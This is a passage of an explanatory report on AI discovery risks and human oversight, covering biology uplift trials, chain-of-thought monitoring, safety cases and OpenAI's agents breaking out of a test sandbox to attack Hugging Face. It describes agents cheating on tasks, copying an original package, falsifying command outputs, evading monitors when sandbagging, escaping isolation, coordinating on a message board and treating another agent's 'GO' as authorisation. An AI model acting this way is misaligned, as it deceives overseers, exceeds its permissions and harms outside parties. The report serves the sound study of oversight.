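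The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. The trial gives no evidence of a large benefit, but it cannot rule out a moderate one.

Other measures were more favourable to the models. People with access to models got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. On one task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

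The models often gave wrong answers on a task that required recommending specific materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did not do better. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, perhaps because videos can show laboratory skills that aren't written down.

The trial ended in August 2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one with 2026 models. Its results also bear more on CB-1 than CB-2, because participants were trying to follow an established procedure, not discover a new one. The trial does not contradict Anthropic's decision to treat its current models as CB-1, since those models are newer than those tested and the trial was too small to rule out useful help.

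### From useful discovery to dangerous discovery

A model that can find a useful compound or a flaw in its developer's software can use much of the same reasoning for a harmful goal.

But a model that can make discoveries through long calculations may still be unable to turn an idea into a practical laboratory plan. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that its new model solved two open problems in black hole physics, one of them largely on its own. Yet in the expert exercise, even with skilled people helping, the same model produced no report that scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

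The need to confirm results through physical experiments is a further obstacle for an attacker. The chemistry projects described earlier had robotic laboratories, suppliers and chemists who worked out why experiments had failed. An attacker would need some equivalent, and others might notice the attempt to acquire it. If automated laboratories become cheap and accept work from anyone, this obstacle will weaken even if the models stay the same.

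For dangerous knowledge to cause a catastrophe, someone must also act on it, the effects must spread, and attempts to stop them must fail. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. If AI made one necessary step ten times as likely and changed nothing else, the pathway would become ten times as likely, but its probability could still be small if it was very small to begin with. Arguing that AI could cause human extinction also requires explaining why nobody would survive or recover, not just showing that a model has found something dangerous.

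The case that AI systems able to make useful discoveries could also make dangerous ones is therefore strongest in software, where OpenAI reports that Astra has already found unknown flaws and turned them into attacks. In biology, the case depends on an ability to make ideas work, which Anthropic did not find in its exercise.

### From failed novices to experts

Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may gain more from AI than the novices in their trial did, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. The novices had to learn basic techniques while also checking the model's advice. An expert already has the techniques and may need help with only one part of a problem. The trial therefore does not rule out that AI gives experts dangerous help, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

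Experts may also be a cause for concern. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). This is the company's own account, and it does not establish that the scientists intended to make a weapon. But the incident shows why a safety case should not rest only on tests with beginners.

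Anthropic's exercise involved experts, but it relied on participants and graders to estimate what would have happened without the model. People may misjudge this, especially after working with the model for two days. In a better test, experts would work on a harmless unsolved problem, with half of them randomly assigned a current model, and outside graders would judge the results without knowing who had used it. If the experts with the model produced feasible new solutions much more often, it would be hard to argue that AI only spreads what is already known. If they did no better, and the trial was large enough to detect a moderate benefit, Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 would have much stronger support.

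## What human overseers can still check, direct and stop

The safeguards in the previous section work only if people can see what a model is doing and intervene in time. Human oversight consists of choosing the goal, following the process, judging the result and stopping the system. People can do one of these well and another badly. A mathematician can judge a finished proof by running it through a checker, without having followed how it was produced. An engineer may watch every step of a runaway program and have no way to switch it off.

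Greater autonomy, more tools and higher speed affect each task differently:

| Task | More autonomy | More tools | More speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | The system sets its own intermediate goals | It can pursue them in places that nobody considered | A goal can change before anyone notices |
| Following the process | Fewer steps wait for a person | Records end up in many different places | The system writes more than anyone can read |
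| Judging the result | The reviewer did not see the work happen | A tool can check the result or help to fake it | Results arrive faster than people can check them |
| Stopping the system | The work has no natural pause for a decision | Stopping does not undo what the system did elsewhere | An hour's delay allows much more activity |

### Choosing the goal

Most published self-improving systems rely on an automatic signal, such as a test score, and people audit the outcome. Chen and colleagues call this having a human on the loop. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change, and in a closed loop nobody does. Chen and colleagues point out that these categories take the goal as given. An overseer could therefore audit every result without asking whether the test still measures anything useful.

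A goal can also be wrong from the start, because people leave out whatever seems obvious to them. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and so might hide things under tables. They collected 26 real cases of AI systems finding unexpected solutions, some of which broke limits the developers had thought secure. But the same kind of search has proposed physics experiments that people first dismissed as impossible and later confirmed. A goal narrow enough to exclude every unwanted solution would probably exclude some discoveries too.

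Even when people choose a goal carefully, an agent may go beyond it. OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after internal tests. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. It was also less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done.

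### When checking is easier than finding

A check is most useful when it almost never accepts a wrong answer. If a fraction p of a system's results are correct, and a reviewer accepts a fraction a of the correct ones and b of the wrong ones, the share of accepted results that are correct is

ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

Suppose a check accepts 95% of correct results and 5% of wrong ones. If half of all the results are correct, 95% of the accepted ones will be correct, but if only one in twenty is correct, that share falls to 50%. A system that produces many bad guesses therefore needs a much stricter check than one that is usually right. A proof checker such as Lean accepts almost no wrong proofs, so bad guesses do little harm. Chen and colleagues rank checks by strength, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom, and find that systems have improved themselves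 most where the check is strong.

Checking a result is no easier than producing it when the only way to check is to repeat the work. To confirm that a training method helps, someone has to train another model, which may take weeks. A reviewer may also need to know what the author left out. If an agent tries 20 useless versions of an analysis, each with a 5% chance of looking significant, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A paper that reports only that version can look sound, and the reviewer would need the record of all 20 to see the problem.

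Checking AI's work already takes up part of the time that AI saves. In a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking the output. Gusev and Bernal Neira also argue that peer review was designed as a second check, after the author's own. When agents write more than their user can read, the work hasn't had that first check.

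### Errors and gaming in AI-written research

An invented reference is among the easiest faults to catch, because anyone can look it up. Checking whether a real paper supports a claim takes longer, because someone has to read the paper. In the skeletal-editing project, the researchers did this and found that Gemini had misread some of its sources.

Weak methods are harder to spot in a large collection of papers. The Fully Automated Research System (FARS) started work on 12 February 2026 and wrote about 166 papers in 417 hours, or one every two and a half hours. A referee who spent a working day on each would need about eight months. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a tool to help scientists decide which papers to read first. It maps papers by similarity, groups reviewers' criticisms, and shows how these faults change over time. It also plots each paper's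 novelty against its review score, so scientists can find unusual papers that deserve a closer look.

Pal and Mueller tried the tool on the first 103 FARS papers. Low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons with existing methods, missing related work and too little statistical testing. But the scores and criticisms came from an automated reviewer, so the tool cannot reveal a fault that this reviewer missed. Pal and Mueller say the tool does not check scientific claims and is meant only to direct experts' attention.

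At least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, according to an online summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). If an agent appeared to succeed on half of such tasks, its success rate without cheating would be at most 42%. The summary also describes an agent that cheated on a problem and widened a confidence interval to make the solution "look plausible". A wider interval normally suggests caution, so a reader who saw only the answer would have had little reason to question it.

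*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software package. The agent obtained the original and copied it into its submission. The automatic scorer accepted the copy, and the agent received a high reward. OpenAI found the case later, when it reviewed the agents' actions and written reasoning. The agent had raised the problem in its notes, writing "We exfiltrated package, but allowed?"

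### Results that people can verify but not understand

Even an honest and correct result can weaken oversight if nobody understands it. Mathematicians can trust the Riemann proof because Lean has checked every step, but if they don't understand the proof, they cannot easily tell which of its ideas would work elsewhere. They may come to depend on the system to suggest the next problem, and so lose some control over the direction of research even though they can still check every answer.

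Programs and plans are riskier because people can usually test them in only some of the situations where they will be used. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, a thousand random tests will miss the fault about 90% of the time. A formal proof can cover every input, but only for the properties somebody thought to specify.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and the company's president, Greg Brockman, make a broader version of this argument. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports their view that even a system that fully followed human intentions could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

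### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

When people cannot judge a result directly, they can look at how the system reached it. Models write out a chain of thought on hard problems, and a second model can read it and flag anything suspicious. OpenAI calls a model more monitorable if its reasoning and actions make suspicious behavior easier to detect. For example, a model that writes about its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

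Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* cites a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called monitoring a model's written reasoning valuable but "fragile". A model does not have to write down everything that affects its behaviour. If developers penalise suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while it continues to cheat.

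OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released GPT-6 Astra, says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test, OpenAI's monitors failed to detect it. Astra could also sometimes evade the monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. It stresses that the evidence comes mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to avoid detection.

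Forkast puts Astra's control over its reasoning at 60.9%, up from 16.1% for Sol. It also says that Astra's design makes its internal processing harder to read, an explanation OpenAI's overview does not give. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that monitorability was lower for answers of most lengths, so the drop was not confined to a few unusual cases.

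OpenAI also reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor notices. If both models misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the monitor caught 90 cases for Sol and 45 for Astra, Astra would get half as many flags without behaving any better. Nobody has shown that this happened, and monitors read a model's actions as well as its reasoning. Still, a fall in flags is harder to interpret when a model's reasoning is less readable. *GPT-6 Astra*, an essay on LessWrong, makes a similar objection and suggests that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not show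 the model is reliable in every setting.

Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a multi-stage monitoring system. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automatic investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors.

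People have to deal with the alarms that a monitor raises. If agents run 100,000 sessions a day and ten are dangerous, a monitor that catches all ten and wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand will raise about 110 alarms, about 100 of them false. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the monitor might then miss a dangerous session.

### From a longer time limit to the Hugging Face attack

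In 2024 Sakana AI reported that its paper-writing system, the AI Scientist, had changed the settings of its own runs. When experiments took too long, it tried to extend the time limit instead of making its program faster. In another run, its script kept relaunching itself. People could find these changes by reading a short piece of code. Sakana recommended running the system in an isolated environment.

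Two years later, isolation failed at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing unreleased models with ExploitGym, in which an agent has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure what the models could do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may have had no known solution.

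The main events were:

- Late May. An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board during training and noticed forbidden access to the internet. The leaders who handled July's security incident did not know how significant this was.
- 4–8 July. The agents' activity knocked out a shared service. OpenAI closed the gaps it had found, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. Agents then set up a new message board.
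- 10–13 July. Agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained a limited amount of private data.
- 16 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- 19 July. An alert at OpenAI led staff to discover that agents had also gained control of one of its own research clusters.
- 20–21 July. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and announced its involvement.

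*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined transcripts from the week of the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. In their written reasoning, they most often said they aimed to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had already found the right answer by cheating but expected the scorer to reject it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had found the answer, so the attack did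 not improve their scores.

In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent also deliberately falsified the record of a command's output. The investigators noticed because the false outputs were obvious tests, such as a command that should have caused a delay but returned at once. They found no successful change to the original records, and only rare signs that agents were trying to deceive people.

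Some agents refused to take part. Another paused because its task did not cover a real company's systems, but continued after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, although no person had given any. People had set the original goal, but by then the agents were taking instructions from one another.

After the discovery, OpenAI paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It locked away the model mainly responsible and paused reward training on the latest models it planned to release for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. In September, another agent got past the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

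### Faulty setup or agents that outrun supervision

OpenAI's account strongly supports the view that better preparation could have prevented the July attack. The company already had monitors for written reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses. The tasks also gave agents no good reason to give up, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

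OpenAI produced these figures itself, after the attack, and improved its monitors using what it had learned. The improved monitors may still miss a different kind of attack.

A hundredfold improvement may also be too small when there are many agents. If each of 1,200 agents had a 10% chance of starting a break-in, at least one would almost certainly do so. If each agent's chance fell to 0.1%, there would still be a 70% chance that at least one did. With 10,000 agents, as in OpenAI's search for a Navier–Stokes proof, a break-in attempt would be practically certain even at that lower rate. One agent can then share what it finds with the rest. By Greenblatt's account, more than 50 agents were posting within a few hours of the first message, and within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task.

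Capable agents can also find faults their overseers don't know about. OpenAI had tested the isolation system, but the agents got past it through flaws nobody had reported. The September escape happened after the company had strengthened its controls. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators called the July attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

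The first view, that the problem is mainly poor setup, explains July better, since people had seen the behaviour in May and the monitor missing in July already existed. Supervision is still not secure, because each repair removes a known fault while more capable models can look for unknown ones, and Astra's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to what it is doing. If the first view is right, escapes per million hours of agent work should fall as companies fix their systems, even as models improve. If agents are instead improving faster than supervision, escapes should keep happening through new gaps, and people should take longer to notice them.

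### Faster stopping and human approval

OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour would probably have been fast enough to limit the July attack, which took days to develop. It would be much less adequate for agents that worked ten times as fast. For an action such as publishing private data, any delay may be too long. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown, which would save time but interrupt more legitimate work.

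Another option is to require human approval before certain actions. Approving every action is impractical, since an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would require 33 hours of human review at two minutes per approval. People could instead approve only the riskiest steps, such as access to an outside network or the start of a physical experiment. The Maria projects provide some evidence that this works in laboratories, since chemists changed plans before the robots ran them. The system must also be able to tell a person's approval from a message that only looks like one, as shown by the agent that obeyed another agent's "GO".

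Isolation reduces the number of actions that need approval. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now thinks it should train its leading models without live access to the internet, and that isolation alone is not enough. Isolation hinders some kinds of research more than others. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes managed with a stored copy of the internet, but a stored copy cannot provide a new measurement from an outside laboratory.

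### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. A company has to state why it thinks a system is safe and give evidence for each part of the argument, so a reviewer can see which parts are weak.

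OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reward-training run, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Its draft guidelines respond directly to the failures in July. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists manual review of training data, tamper-proof records of agent activity, and automatic graders that cannot see a model's reasoning, so that training cannot directly reward a model for making its reasoning look innocent. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each case, any of whom could veto the run, and that training should stop automatically if nobody answers a serious alert in time.

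These rules take up senior staff's time, and OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that internal tests can lead a company to cancel a planned product. It is weaker evidence that safety cases work, because ordinary tests of the model's behaviour found the problem. The guidelines cover only reward training, not later use. In the version OpenAI describes, the people with a veto work for the company.

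### Outside investigators and shared limits

Outsiders have less reason to protect a company's schedule, but they depend on the company for access. METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts. They counted the participants, worked out the agents' aims and found the false records.

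But the investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned remedies. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company also limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. The warning in May and the break-in to OpenAI's own cluster fell outside those dates. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and proposed legally requiring companies to accept independent investigations of serious incidents, with access like that of American transport-accident investigators.

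METR wants outside investigators to trace the causes of misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a company's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. At the current pace, a company might release another model before the investigation ended, so METR also suggests quicker, narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts.

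A company that pauses to fix its safeguards also risks falling behind competitors. OpenAI says its own pause hurt it competitively, and that it did not know whether other companies applied comparable standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi. InfoCom reports that Altman and Brockman want shared standards to include capability limits that companies could exceed only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The test for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

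OpenAI proposes to set the limits mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower values are better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can discover. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.
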